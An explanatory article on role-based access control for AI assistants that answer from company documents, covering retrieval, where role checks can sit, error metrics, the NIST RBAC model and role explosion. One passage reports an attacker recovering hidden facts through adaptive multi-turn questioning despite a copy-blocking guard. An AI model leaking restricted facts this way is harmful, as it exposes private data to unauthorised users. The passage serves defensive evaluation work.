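# Role-based access control for AI assistants: classical roles, natural-language roles and the problem of scale

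## How does an AI assistant answer from private documents, and who decides what it may say?

Access control in computer security governs who may use which resource, and in what way. Most organisations use role-based access control (RBAC), in which an administrator attaches permissions to a job role such as "accountant" and assigns the role to people, and software enforces the permissions. RBAC suits files, databases and applications, where a request names a particular resource and the system either grants or refuses access.

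An organisation's AI assistant takes a question in ordinary language, finds relevant passages in the organisation's own documents and uses a large language model (LLM), a model trained to continue text, to write a reply. People ask the assistant questions instead of requesting particular files, and the answer to one question may be spread across several files, only some of which the person asking is allowed to open.

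Suppose a company runs such an assistant for an HR partner, a finance analyst and a sales manager. The assistant can search a salary table, a memo about a planned reorganisation, and a price list with each customer's discounts. The company's policy, the full set of rules for which requests are allowed, fits in a small grid.

| | Salary table | Reorganisation memo | Price list |
|---|---|---|---|
| HR partner | may read | may read | may not read |
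| Finance analyst | may read | may not read | may read |
| Sales manager | may not read | may not read | may read |

### One question, from login to answer

The sales manager wants to know what a senior engineer earns. She first has to log in, with a password and probably a code on her phone. This is authentication, which the US standards institute NIST defines as verifying the identity of a user, process or device. It establishes that the session belongs to her. Authorisation determines what she may read; one definition under NIST's *authorization* entry is the decision to permit or deny a subject access to system objects. Either can fail while the other works. An intruder with a stolen password gets every permission of the person he impersonates, even if the authorisation rules work correctly. If a rule is missing, the system leaks information to someone whose identity it has correctly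 verified.

AI assistants change little about authentication. Microsoft, for example, says its 365 Copilot assistant uses the multifactor login that a company has already set up for its other Microsoft services. The difficulties are in authorisation, and they start with how the assistant puts its answer together.

After the sales manager types her question, the assistant's software assembles the text that the LLM will receive. The text starts with the system prompt, a set of standing instructions from whoever runs the assistant, which users do not normally see. The instructions might be to answer only from the passages supplied and to say when they do not contain the answer. The software can state the user's role in the same text. Almheiri, Kongrat and colleagues (2025) did this in *Role-Aware Language Models for Secure and Contextualized Access Control in Organizations* by putting the word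 "Position", followed by the role, before each question.

The model can take in only a limited amount of text at a time, so the software must choose which passages to include. It does this with embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a piece of text. A separate, smaller model produces them, and texts with similar meanings get lists that are close together. The software has already cut the three documents into passages and embedded each one. It then embeds the question in the same way and looks for the nearest passages. This finds things that a keyword search would miss. In an example from Microsoft, a search for an email in which a colleague praised a vendor also matches words such as "elated" and "amazed".

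A common measure of nearness is cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two lists and ignores their lengths:

similarity(q, d) = (q · d) / (|q| × |d|)

Here q · d is the sum of the products of matching entries, and |q| is the length of q, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Real embeddings have hundreds of entries, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. Let the question be (4, 3), a passage from the salary table (3, 4) and a passage from the price list (−7, 24). The salary passage scores (12 + 12) / (5 × 5) = 0.96, and the price passage scores (−28 + 72) / (5 × 25) = 0.35. Lorenzo, Drago and colleagues (2025) set the cut-off at 0.5 by trial in *ARBITER*, a prototype that adds role checks to this kind of assistant. With that cut-off, only the salary passage goes through.

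The calculation does not use the sales manager's identity or role. If the HR partner asks the same question in the same words, the salary passage again scores 0.96. Similarity measures topic, so a passage can score high even if the user is not allowed to read it.

The software then pastes the chosen passages into the prompt, alongside the system prompt and the question. Finding passages relevant to a question and placing them in the prompt before the model answers is called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). RAG is attractive because it keeps the documents outside the model. *A Simple Architecture for Enterprise Large Language Model Applications* (Özgür and Uygun, 2024) gives the example of a model trained in 2023, which cannot answer questions about the Euro 2024 football championship unless somebody supplies the results. Similarly, when a company raises salaries, it can update the assistant's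 information by replacing a document, without changing the model.

Finally, the model writes its answer one word (more exactly, one fragment of a word) at a time, each time computing how probable every possible continuation is. In Özgür and Uygun's example, the model is given "My favorite food is a" and adds "Döner", then takes the longer text as its new input and adds "with", and so on. In our company, the model answers that a senior engineer earns between £52,000 and £61,000. The sales manager has now learned something she isn't allowed to know under the policy, although she never opened the salary table.

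### Where a check could stand

There are four places in this sequence where the assistant could have stopped her.

Software can check a question against the user's role and refuse it before any search begins. In ARBITER, Lorenzo and colleagues give an LLM a short description of every role and instruct it to work out which roles could be asking the question, ignoring the user's actual role. It then compares the result with that role. In our company, it would assign the question about engineers' pay to HR or finance and refuse the sales manager. The check can fail when the wording doesn't reveal what information the answer needs. For example, "Why did our costs go up in March?" may lead straight to the salary table without mentioning pay.

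Each stored passage can carry a label listing the roles allowed to read it, and at retrieval ordinary software can leave out every passage whose label does not match the user's role. Özgür and Uygun propose this kind of metadata filter. Microsoft describes something similar for Copilot, whose index covers a whole organisation's files but returns a result only if the user already has access to the content. Microsoft is describing its own product and includes no test. The benefit of exact labels is clearest when documents resemble each other. In an example from *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), an insurance officer may see claim 4471, which is in her queue, but not claim 4472. Two claims of the same type may have nearly the same embedding, so the system needs the label to tell them apart. A separate section discusses whether such a filter is enough by itself.

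The company can rely on the model itself to apply the rules, either by writing them into the system prompt or by fine-tuning the model. Fine-tuning is further training on selected examples, which alters the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. It costs much less than the original training. Özgür and Uygun give rough figures of 12 days on some 6,000 graphics processors and $2 million to train a model from scratch, against about a day to fine-tune it. A cheaper variant trains an adapter, a small set of added weights that can be switched on or off without changing the original ones. In *Role-Conditioned Refusals* (2025), Klisura, Khoury and colleagues trained adapters for two models on examples that combined a question, the layout of a database, a role's permissions and the right outcome. About half of the outcomes were working database queries, and the rest were "Access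 Denied".

Software can also check the finished answer before the user sees it. *Beyond Training* (2026) describes such output filters as a layer between model and user that blocks or modifies text that breaches a policy. A separate classifier, the answering model itself or a set of fixed rules can do the checking. Unlike the other checks, this one can examine the actual reply, but it runs only after the salary passage has already been in the prompt.

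A designer can combine these, as Lorenzo and colleagues do in ARBITER, which checks the question, adds the role to the search and checks the answer. Where access is controlled largely determines who decides what the assistant may say. With a metadata filter, a person decides in advance which roles may read the salary table, and the software only compares labels. With ARBITER's role descriptions, a person writes the description, but a model decides what it implies for each question.

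### Why a text generator is not a database

If the sales manager had sent her request to the HR database, the outcome would be certain. In the formal rule given by Klisura and colleagues, each user u has a set of allowed tables, T(u), and for each table t a set of allowed columns, C(u, t). A query complies with the policy if every table it touches belongs to T(u) and every column it touches belongs to the matching C(u, t). A short program can check this with the same result every time. Klisura and colleagues used such a program to label more than 55,000 combinations of question and role as PERMIT or DENY.

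An LLM contains no access rule. It generates likely text, and Klisura and colleagues point out that the same question can get a different answer when the phrasing or context changes. The model also has no built-in way to know who is asking, and it receives the user's role only as text in the prompt. An operator can remove the randomness by always choosing the most probable word, which makes the answers to identical prompts nearly identical. But users often reword their questions, and a reworded question can still get a different answer.

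It is also harder to say what counts as withholding. A database can leave a row out of its result, but a generated sentence can reveal a row's content without reproducing any of it. For example, "engineers cost us about twice as much as sales staff" discloses a good deal of the salary table without stating any salary. An answer can also combine sources, as when an estimate of what the reorganisation would save in wages draws on both the memo and the salary table. The HR partner is allowed to read both, but the finance analyst is allowed to read only the table, and there is no single row the system could withhold from him.

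*Protection Is Not One Event* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 118 papers on defences for RAG systems, also reports an experiment with a guard that stops a system from repeating its sources by blocking matching runs of eight words or word fragments. The guard reduced copying of longer stretches to 0.0%, but an attacker who could ask three questions, adapting each to the previous reply, still recovered 48.3% of the hidden facts from the model Qwen3-8B. The guard did not use roles, so this figure does not measure how often access control fails, but it does show that a system can reveal private facts without copying the text that contains them.

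### Counting the two errors

Since nobody can prove that such a system always applies the policy, researchers test it on requests whose right outcome they know. They count false permits, where the system answers a forbidden request, and false refusals, where it denies an allowed one.

| | Assistant answers | Assistant refuses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allowed requests | 152 | 8 (false refusals) | 160 |
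| Forbidden requests | 10 (false permits) | 30 | 40 |

The false permit rate is the share of forbidden requests that got an answer, 10 / 40 = 25%. The false refusal rate is the share of allowed requests that got a refusal, 8 / 160 = 5%. The two rates should be reported separately because a false permit is harder to undo. An HR partner who is wrongly refused can open the salary table herself, but a sales manager who has read about the reorganisation will still know about it after the error is found.

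Papers on machine learning more often report precision, recall and F1. To compute them one first names one of the two outcomes "positive". Precision is the share of the system's positive decisions that were right. Recall is the share of truly positive cases that the system caught. F1 is their harmonic mean, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which falls sharply if either is low. The trouble is in the naming. Here is the same assistant, on the same 200 requests, under both choices:

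| Positive class | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grant | 152 / 162 = 0.94 | 152 / 160 = 0.95 | 0.94 |
| Refuse | 30 / 38 = 0.79 | 30 / 40 = 0.75 | 0.77 |

F1 is not symmetric between the classes, as *On evaluation metrics for medical applications of artificial intelligence* warns. This makes scores in access-control research easy to misread, because studies differ in which class they treat as positive. Lorenzo and colleagues and Klisura and colleagues treat refusing as positive, so every false permit lowers their recall. Almheiri and colleagues treat granting as positive, as does *Towards Harnessing the Power of LLMs for ABAC Policy Mining* (2025), a study of using models to derive access rules from existing permissions. In these two studies, false permits lower precision and false refusals lower recall. Even "false positive" changes meaning, from an employee wrongly turned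 away in ARBITER to unauthorised access in the work of Almheiri and colleagues. A good F1 can also hide frequent false permits. One of Almheiri and colleagues' classifiers, built on the small language model BERT, scored 90.3% on one dataset while granting 29.8% of the requests it should have denied.

Given precision (P), recall (R) and the numbers of allowed (A) and forbidden (D) requests, both error rates can be recovered. If refusing is the positive class:

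- false permit rate = 1 − R
- false refusal rate = R × D × (1/P − 1) / A

For our company, R × D = 0.75 × 40 = 30 correct refusals. Dividing by the precision of 30/38 gives 38 refusals in total. Of these, 8 were wrong, and 8 / 160 is the 5% found above. If granting is the positive class, the two rates swap places in the formulas, and so do A and D. An F1 score alone cannot be converted.

*ESR Essentials*, a guide for radiologists, cautions that precision, accuracy and F1 all depend on how common the positive class is, which here means forbidden requests. Suppose the same assistant still permits 25% of forbidden requests and refuses 5% of allowed ones, but now receives 160 forbidden requests and 40 allowed ones. Its F1 on refusals rises from 0.77 to 0.85 with no improvement in the assistant. Accuracy, the share of all decisions that were right, can mislead even more. Google's teaching material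 on classifiers describes a model that always predicts the common outcome, and so is 99% accurate when the rare outcome occurs 1% of the time. Similarly, if one request in a hundred were forbidden, an assistant that answered every request would be 99% accurate with a false permit rate of 100%.

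## What is role-based access control, and where did it come from?

False permits and false refusals are errors measured against a policy, so someone must write the policy down first. For three people and three documents, a grid showing who can access what is enough. An organisation with thousands of employees needs a shorter policy, which role-based access control provides by granting access to jobs instead of individuals.

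### Lists, labels and roles

The simplest way to record a policy is an access-control list (ACL), which is stored with a resource and names the users or groups that may use it, and how. Multics, an operating system that MIT, Bell Labs and General Electric began building in the 1960s, kept such a list with each file. In our company, the salary table's list would contain the HR partner and the finance analyst. To find out everything the finance analyst can open, however, an administrator has to check every resource's list. O'Connor and Loomis (2010), in *2010 Economic Analysis of Role-Based Access Control*, a study NIST commissioned, add that employees request the access they need but rarely request its removal. Over time the lists drift from the policy the organisation intended.

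In 1983 the US Defense Department published its Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria, which specified two models of access control. Under discretionary access control, users decide who else may use the resources they control, and anyone with access can generally pass it on. Systems often implement this model with ACLs. If the finance analyst controlled the salary table, he could let the sales manager read it without asking anybody. Under mandatory access control, the system compares a sensitivity label on each document, such as "secret", with the clearance of the person requesting it, and users cannot override the result.

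A single ranking of secrecy levels cannot express even our company's small grid. The HR partner may read the reorganisation memo but not the price list, and the sales manager may read the price list but not the memo, so each document would need a higher level than the other. Military labels can also include need-to-know categories, called compartments, which would remove the contradiction. But the military model is designed to stop information flowing from higher levels to lower ones, which is not most companies' main concern.

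Ferraiolo and Kuhn (1992), in *Role-Based Access Controls*, argued that neither model suited most companies and civilian agencies. Employees in such organisations use information that belongs to the organisation, so they have no business giving it away at their discretion. What they may do depends on their job. A hospital lets a doctor prescribe medicine, and the doctor should not be able to hand that right to a nurse. Software had used roles in an ad hoc way since the 1970s, and Ferraiolo and Kuhn, who both worked at NIST, gave the idea a general definition in three rules:

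- A user can carry out a transaction only if she has an active role.
- Her active role must be one that she is authorised to take on.
- The transaction must be one that her active role is authorised to perform.

By "transaction" they meant a program together with the data it works on. In their example, a bank teller records deposits and an accounting supervisor records corrections. Both need to read and write the same files, so a system that controls only reading and writing cannot separate the two jobs. The rules all take the form "only if", so a system can add further restrictions. For example, it can give a trainee the supervisor role but withhold some of that role's transactions.

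Over the next few years, researchers and vendors used the word "role" for different things. In *Role-Based Access Control Models*, Sandhu, Coyne and colleagues (1996) organised these uses into a family of four models, now usually known as RBAC96. The base model, RBAC0, contains users, roles, permissions and sessions. RBAC1 adds hierarchies of roles, RBAC2 adds constraints, and RBAC3 has both. Ferraiolo and Kuhn had classed RBAC as a form of mandatory control, because users cannot pass their permissions on. Sandhu and colleagues instead called it neutral, since an organisation could configure it to let users decide whether to pass permissions on.

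Sandhu and colleagues also explained how a role differs from a group, which is normally a set of users. On a Unix system it is easy to look up the members of a group, but finding out what the group can open generally means searching the whole file system, and the owner of any directory can give the group more access. A role connects a set of users to a set of permissions. They expected both sets to be about equally easy to look up, and a small number of people to control them. They remarked that many products described as role-based failed one or both of these requirements.

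*The NIST Model for Role-Based Access Control* (Sandhu, Ferraiolo and Kuhn, 2000), presented at a workshop in Berlin, combined the NIST model and the RBAC96 family into a proposed common standard. After comments from other researchers, Ferraiolo, Sandhu and colleagues published a revised version, *Proposed NIST Standard for Role-Based Access Control* (2001). They included only features that were established in the research literature and had at least one working implementation. According to NIST's *Role Based Access Control RBAC* page, the American National Standards Institute (ANSI) adopted the model as standard 359-2004 on 11 February 2004, and a revision followed in 2012.

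### The model, applied to the salary table

To keep people apart from their roles, let the HR partner be Helen, the finance analyst Felix and the sales manager Sara. In the notation of Sandhu and colleagues, the company's policy looks like this:

| Symbol | Meaning | In our company |
|---|---|---|
| U | users | Helen, Felix, Sara |
| R | roles | HR partner, finance analyst, sales manager |
| P | permissions | read salary table, read reorganisation memo, read price list |
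| UA | user assignment, a set of pairs (user, role) | (Helen, HR partner), (Felix, finance analyst), (Sara, sales manager) |
| PA | permission assignment, a set of pairs (permission, role) | five pairs, one for each "may read" in the grid |
| S | sessions | Helen's login this morning, for example |

Both assignments are many-to-many. One person can hold several roles, and several roles can include the same permission. For example, the HR partner and finance analyst roles share a permission on the salary table. Neither assignment links a person directly to a permission.

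A session belongs to one user, who activates some or all of her roles in it. Writing user(s) for the owner of session s, and roles(s) for the roles active in it, the model requires that

roles(s) ⊆ { r : (user(s), r) ∈ UA }

so nobody can activate a role she does not hold. The access decision is then:

permit(s, p) if and only if some role r in roles(s) has (p, r) ∈ PA

Suppose Helen logs in and asks to read the salary table, so the permission p is "read salary table". UA contains the pair (Helen, HR partner), so she can activate that role. Once she does, roles(s) = {HR partner}. PA contains (read salary table, HR partner), so the system permits the request. Sara can activate only the sales manager role. PA does not contain (read salary table, sales manager), so the system refuses the same request from her.

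Sara's request fails without a rule against her, because permissions in this model only grant access and a request fails when no active role supplies the permission. Adding a role therefore never takes access away. If Felix covers for Sara during her holiday and activates both his role and hers, his session has the permissions of both. Sandhu and colleagues instead treat a prohibition as a constraint on the configuration, such as a rule that nobody may hold two particular roles.

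Sessions help with least privilege, the principle that users should have no more access than their task requires. Someone with a powerful role can leave it inactive during ordinary work and activate it when necessary. If Helen logs in without activating the HR partner role, she cannot read the salary table in that session.

### Roles that inherit from other roles

In a role hierarchy, senior roles inherit the permissions of their juniors. Every employee of our company may read the staff handbook, so an administrator can attach that permission once, to a role called "employee", and make the other roles senior to it, which is less tedious than attaching it to every role. We can also add an HR director role, senior to HR partner.

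Mathematically, the hierarchy is a partial order, written ≥, with three properties. Every role inherits from itself. Inheritance passes through intermediate roles, so the HR director inherits from the employee role via HR partner. Two different roles can't inherit from each other, since they would have identical permissions and one would be redundant. The order is partial because some roles, such as HR partner and sales manager, are neither senior nor junior to each other.

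The access decision now has to look down the hierarchy:

permit(s, p) if and only if some role r in roles(s) and some role r′ with r ≥ r′ have (p, r′) ∈ PA

When the HR director asks for the salary table, r is HR director and r′ is HR partner. The system permits the request because PA contains (read salary table, HR partner), even though no pair in PA links the HR director role to the table. A user can also activate any role junior to one she holds, so the director can log in as an ordinary employee.

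Inheritance can give a manager too much access. Sandhu and colleagues describe test engineers who do not want their project supervisor to read unfinished work, and propose a private role that inherits from the test engineer role. The engineers move to the private role, and the administrator assigns the sensitive permissions only to it. The supervisor still inherits from the test engineer role, but does not get the sensitive permissions.

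### Separation of duty

Some permissions are dangerous only when one person holds them together. For example, a person who can both initiate and authorise a payment can pay herself. O'Connor and Loomis cite the French bank Société Générale, where a trader had a combination of permissions that let him create fictitious trades, and the bank lost €4.9 billion. Separation of duty means dividing such a task between people, so that fraud requires two of them to collude.

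In the 2001 proposal, Ferraiolo and colleagues define a static constraint as a set of roles and a number n, where no user may hold n or more roles from the set. For payments, the set is {initiator, authoriser} and n is 2, so no user may hold both roles. A larger n is less strict. If purchasing involves four roles and n is 3, an employee may hold any two of them. The system can enforce the constraint when an administrator assigns roles, before anyone attempts a payment.

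Role hierarchies complicate these constraints. Suppose test engineer and programmer are mutually exclusive roles, and a project supervisor inherits from both. Sandhu and colleagues thought some organisations would accept this and others would not, and left the choice open. Ferraiolo and colleagues count inherited roles as well as assigned ones, so under their definition anyone who holds the supervisor role breaks the constraint.

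Small offices may not have enough staff for a static rule. A dynamic constraint lets one person hold both roles but limits when she can use them. Ferraiolo and Kuhn would allow an employee to initiate some payments and authorise others, provided that she never authorises one she initiated. To enforce this, the system needs a record of who initiated each payment, which roles alone do not provide. The 2001 proposal instead limits the roles that can be active together in a session, so a cashier who is also a cashier supervisor must drop the first role before taking up the second. This rule would still allow an employee to initiate a payment in the morning, log out, return as an authoriser and approve it.

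Sandhu and colleagues point out that all of these constraints fail if one person has two user accounts.

### How much work roles save

Suppose a company has 1,000 users, each of whom needs 500 permissions. If administrators assign permissions directly, they have to maintain 1,000 × 500 = 500,000 entries. Now suppose that the staff fall into 20 jobs, and that everyone in the same job needs the same 500 permissions:

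- permission assignments: 20 × 500 = 10,000
- user assignments: 1,000 × 1 = 1,000
- total: 11,000

That is about one forty-fifth of the original number. A role hierarchy reduces it further. If 100 of the 500 permissions are common to all 20 jobs, the company can attach them to an employee role and keep the other 400 in each job's own role. The permission assignments fall to 20 × 400 + 100 = 8,100, plus 20 links that let the job roles inherit the employee role's permissions.

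The difference is greatest when something changes. A new recruit needs one entry instead of 500. If 50 people do the same job and all need access to a new application, the administrator adds one entry to the role instead of 50 to the individuals. Ferraiolo and Kuhn expected the content of roles to change slowly while people came and went. In that case, most of the routine work is adding and removing members, which Sandhu and colleagues note takes less technical skill than deciding what a role should contain.

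The saving depends on people sharing permissions. With R roles of 500 permissions each, the company has 500R + 1,000 entries, which is below 500,000 only if R is less than 998. A company that needs almost as many roles as it has staff, a problem known as role explosion, saves few or no entries.

### What the model guarantees

Because the policy consists of finite sets of pairs, the question "who can read this?" is decidable, so a program can always compute the answer in a finite number of steps. For the salary table, the program finds the roles that PA pairs with "read salary table", which are HR partner and finance analyst. It adds every role senior to those, here HR director, and lists the users whom UA pairs with any of the three. It can also follow the same relations in the other direction to list everything that Felix can open.

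Such an answer describes the current configuration. Under discretionary control, an owner might grant someone else access a minute later, and Sandhu and colleagues note that the effects of even fairly simple rules for passing on rights are often hard to analyse. RBAC narrows the problem by leaving changes to administrators. RBAC96 gives them separate administrative roles, each covering a limited part of the hierarchy. For example, the chief security officer might let one administrator add members to a project role but not remove them.

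Ferraiolo and colleagues required products to be able to list a role's users and a user's roles, but left the review of permissions by role optional because many well-accepted systems did not provide it. A company could therefore buy a product that conforms to the core standard and still have trouble finding out which roles can read its salary table.

Administrators also revoke access centrally. When Sara leaves the company, an administrator deletes her user assignments and she loses every permission that came with them. She must also lose those permissions in any open session, because a session may contain only roles its user holds. When somebody changes jobs, the administrator removes the old role and adds a new one. Access often accumulates because the administrator forgets to remove the old role. If Felix moves to HR and keeps his finance role, he can still read the price list, because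 his sessions can use both roles.

Roles let auditors check a policy in terms that managers understand. One of O'Connor and Loomis's respondents said that managers could judge whether somebody should have a business role but could not interpret the names of mainframe transactions. Public companies have a legal reason to make these checks, because the US Sarbanes-Oxley Act requires them to report on the internal controls that keep their financial data accurate. O'Connor and Loomis found that roles saved administrators 136 hours for each certification of a system, but did not significantly reduce the time that business managers spent on certification.

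The basic model does not check whether a policy is sensible. If a security officer attached every permission to every role, the configuration would be valid and the system would enforce it. The model also does not track information after somebody has read it. Helen may open the salary table and copy a figure into a document that Sara's role can read, and the system would then grant Sara's request for that document. The military model was designed to prevent such leaks by restricting writing as well as reading.

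### What NIST's economic study found

O'Connor and Loomis, of the research institute RTI International, estimated how far American organisations had adopted roles and what they had gained from them. Between July and September 2010 they surveyed managers responsible for access control. More than 150 firms gave enough information for the economic analysis. The organisations that took part in the survey or interviews employed about 2 million people, or 4.5% of the workforce of organisations with more than 500 employees in the industries studied.

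They estimated that the share of employees at such organisations with at least some permissions managed through roles rose from 10.7% in 2002 to 40.5% by 2009, and they forecast 50.5% for the end of 2010. NIST's project page describes this as a majority of users "using RBAC", which is generous, because the total includes people whose roles govern only part of their access and whose other systems may still use ACLs. Roles were the main mechanism in 56% of HR systems but only 27% of directory services, which hold an organisation's accounts and groups, and 20% of web services. Firms that combined methods nearly always combined roles with ACLs.

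The financial gains came mostly from a source that many IT managers had not expected. They had thought that roles would chiefly save time in setting up access for staff. For 2009, O'Connor and Loomis estimated these annual savings, using a financial services firm with 10,000 employees as the example:

| Source of saving | Per employee | Firm of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewing and maintaining the policy | $110.74 | $1,107,400 |
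| New staff spending less time without the access they need | $29.80 | $298,000 |
| Administrators' time assigning and removing permissions | $2.38 | $23,800 |
| Total | $142.92 | $1,429,200 |

The administrators' saving is small because their tasks were already short. Giving a new user existing permissions took 12.4 minutes with ACLs and 6.9 with roles. Shorter waits for access saved more. New staff got their permissions 6.6 hours sooner on average, and respondents judged people to be only 58% productive while waiting. Policy maintenance gives the largest saving because it recurs every year for every employee and takes the time of both IT staff and business managers.

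Introducing roles cost an average of $241 per employee and took about 18 months, so the firm of 10,000 would spend $2.41 million. Once the roles were in use, it would recover that in about 20 months at the estimated rate of saving. More than four-fifths of the cost was labour, mainly for defining the roles and mapping people and permissions to them. For the whole country from 1994 to 2009, O'Connor and Loomis put the savings at $11.1 billion and the adoption costs at $5.0 billion, a net gain of about $6.1 billion. They attributed $1.1 billion of this to NIST, assuming that without its work RBAC would have arrived a year later and cost software firms more to develop.

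They called their figures conservative because they left out smaller firms and put no price on better security. But they may have overestimated the benefits. They recruited respondents through an IT research firm, an auditors' association and IT blogs, which probably reached people with more interest in access control than most. The time savings are respondents' own estimates of work with and without roles, not measurements of the same firm before and after. The finding that most of the benefit comes from reviewing the policy is more robust than the total, because that benefit is almost four times as large as the next largest.

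Among firms that had adopted roles, 84% said roles had made their access control policy more efficient to maintain, but 55% had trouble because applications defined roles differently. Others found that some mixtures of users and workflows had too many exceptions for fixed roles to cover. One organisation had created so many roles that assigning and maintaining them became an unexpected burden.

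## Why do roles and permissions become hard to keep as documents multiply?

Roles save work when many people share a job and the job's permissions change slowly. Both conditions are harder to meet in large document collections, where a person's access comes to depend on more than her job and new documents arrive every day, each needing a decision about who may read it. People who say role-based access control "does not scale" may mean that it takes too much work to write the policy, label the documents or evaluate each request. These kinds of work grow for different reasons, and a method that reduces one often increases another.

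### How 39 values become 4,000 roles

Suppose our company grows to 20 departments, 10 regions, 4 grades of seniority and 5 confidential projects, each with its own clearance. If access can depend on all four, there are 20 × 10 × 4 × 5 = 4,000 possible combinations, and each may need its own role, even though only 20 + 10 + 4 + 5 = 39 separate values describe them all.

Permissions in the classical model add up, so it isn't enough to create 39 roles, one for each value, and give every employee the four that apply. For example, a document may be meant only for finance staff in Germany. If an administrator attaches its permission to the finance role, finance staff in every region can read it. If she attaches it to the Germany role, German sales staff can read it too. If she attaches it to both, all of these people can read it. The model cannot require two roles at once, so she has to create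 a third role, "finance, Germany", and do the same for every other combination that matters.

*Role Explosion*, a documentation page from the identity-management software maker Evolveum, gives a small example in which three bank jobs in three cities produce nine roles, one for each job in each city. It adds that an organisation with a thousand employees can easily end up with a few thousand roles, but gives no measurements.

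The 4,000 roles also make each permission harder to assign. A document open to the whole finance department needs an entry for each of the department's 10 × 4 × 5 = 200 roles, unless those roles inherit from a common one. Inheritance may be less common in practice than in theory. Condori Fernandez, Franqueira and Wieringa (2012) surveyed practitioners for *Report on the Survey of Role-Based Access Control (RBAC) in practice*. For enterprise-wide applications, 34% said that role hierarchies were often used, and 25% said seldom or never.

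### How many roles organisations have

An organisation never strictly needs more roles than it has users, because an administrator could give each person a private role. If a firm of 1,000 people has 4,000 roles, somebody has created roles in advance for combinations of permissions that nobody holds, or has left old roles in place.

The best published count of roles comes from Dresdner Bank, a German bank with 50,659 employees, which had run its own role system since 1990. Schaad, Moffett and Jacob (2001) explain in *The Role-Based Access Control System of a European Bank* that each role combined an official position, such as clerk or group manager, with a job function, such as financial analyst. The bank had 65 positions and 368 functions, so 23,920 roles were possible, though many combinations, such as a secretary who sits on the board, do not occur in practice. It used about 1,300 roles,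 or 5% of those possible, for about 40,000 users, which is about one role for every 31 people.

The count is low partly because the bank's system checked a financial advisor's branch separately from his role. An advisor could open only the accounts at his own branch, and with 1,459 branches, including the branch in the role could have turned one advisor role into more than a thousand. The count also omits several hundred consultants and temporary staff, to whom administrators gave applications directly. The bank wanted to give some rights directly to permanent employees too, and to set limits such as a right to sign contracts up to DM 100,000, but its system could do neither.

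In the survey by Condori Fernandez and colleagues, 67% of respondents agreed that enterprise applications have at least ten times as many users as roles, and 17% disagreed. Only about 28 of the 3,801 people invited completed the survey, so the percentages are rough. Respondents often combined roles with other methods, and Condori Fernandez and colleagues suggest this may be how they kept the number of roles down. Dresdner Bank fits that explanation, since it checks the branch separately.

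### Designing roles, or mining them

Somebody has to decide what the roles are, a task known as role engineering. *Making RBAC Work in Dynamic, Fast-Changing Corporate Environments* (Dimov, 2008), an undergraduate thesis about firms such as investment banks, describes a widely used version of the top-down approach. Analysts divide each job into tasks and each task into scenarios, sequences of steps such as those for withdrawing money from a cash machine. They list the permissions each step needs and combine them for the job. This takes a lot of managers' time, and they may not know exactly what their staff do.

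Working from the bottom up means starting with the permissions that people already have and looking for groups that could serve as roles. This is called role mining. *Bi-objective Optimization in Role Mining* (2024) defines the basic problem. Its input is a set of users U, a set of permissions P, a relation UPA ⊆ U × P that records who currently has which permission, and a number r. The task is to find at most r roles, with a user assignment UA and a permission assignment PA, such that

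(u, p) ∈ UPA if and only if some role ρ has (u, ρ) ∈ UA and (ρ, p) ∈ PA

In other words, everyone must end up with exactly the permissions they had before. Tripunitara (2024), in *Minimizing the Number of Roles in Bottom-Up Role-Mining using Maximal Biclique Enumeration*, gives an example with five users and five permissions, here called a to e:

| User | Current permissions | Mined roles |
|---|---|---|
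| 1 | a, b, c | {a, b}, {a, c} |
| 2 | a, c, d | {a, c}, {d} |
| 3 | a, b, c, e | {a, b}, {a, c}, {e} |
| 4 | a, b, e | {a, b}, {e} |
| 5 | d, e | {d}, {e} |

The policy needs at least four roles. With four, it has 11 user assignments and 6 permission assignments, 17 in total, compared with 15 direct assignments before. Using the fewest roles therefore does not guarantee the least administration, particularly when few people share permissions.

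One can find the smallest set of roles for five users by hand, but the general problem is NP-hard. This means that no known algorithm solves every case in a time that grows only polynomially with the size of the input, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. If they are right, no efficient algorithm can even guarantee a result within a factor of n^δ of the minimum, for an input of size n and any δ between 0 and 1. With δ = 0.5, for example, the factor is the square root of n, so the guarantee gets worse as the organisation grows. *Constrained Role Mining* (2012) proves that deciding whether k roles are enough is still NP-complete when each role may hold at most t permissions.

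Tripunitara shows that finding the smallest set of roles is often easier for real inputs than in the worst case. He searched for the largest possible blocks of users who all share the same permissions, since a smallest set of roles can always be built from such blocks, and then used a general-purpose solver to choose the fewest blocks that covered every existing permission. Combined with an earlier method that shrinks the input first, this found the minimum for 22 of 37 recent benchmark datasets.

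The other 15 benchmarks needed heuristics, which give no guarantee. An older heuristic finished within two and a half minutes but produced between 51% and 230% more roles than the known solutions. In one dataset it found 99 roles where 30 were enough. Tripunitara's own heuristic matched the known number on three of the 15 and came within 13% on eight more, taking between an hour and a half and 21 hours each. He had to split the remaining four because they were too large for his server's memory, and on one of them his result was worse than the older heuristic's. An overnight mining job is tolerable if a company runs it once a year. But most of the benchmarks seem to come from existing role-based policies, so they contain a tidy set of roles to recover, and there may be no such set in a company whose permissions have accumulated over twenty years.

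Mining also treats existing permissions as correct. If Felix kept his finance access after moving to HR, an exact method will preserve it. Approximate methods can drop unusual permissions like this one, but they introduce other errors. *Bi-objective Optimization in Role Mining* distinguishes a user who loses a permission she had, which leads to false refusals, from one who gains a permission she did not have, which leads to false permits. A count of total differences does not show which error the new roles will cause.

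Dimov adds that mined roles often match the organisation's structure poorly and go out of date quickly where duties change fast. An "analyst" in an investment bank, for example, may do any of several jobs, move between projects and stand in for a colleague. He reports that many researchers favour combining the two approaches.

### What documents add

Dresdner Bank's system controlled a little over 60 applications, but a company with a million documents has at least a million permissions, one to read each document. An administrator has to connect each permission with the right roles. The usual shortcut is to set access on folders, which are far fewer, and let the files inherit the setting. Access then depends on where somebody happened to save the document.

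New documents arrive faster than jobs change. Suppose staff create 2,000 a day, and a person takes 30 seconds to look at and label each one. That is almost 17 hours of work a day, or two full-time employees. Labelling the existing million documents would take one person about five years.

It is often unclear who should choose a document's label. HR is responsible for the salary table, but six people from three departments may have edited a slide deck whose original author has left. The IT staff can change the deck's label but do not know what it should be, and the people who understand the content may not know what the labels mean.

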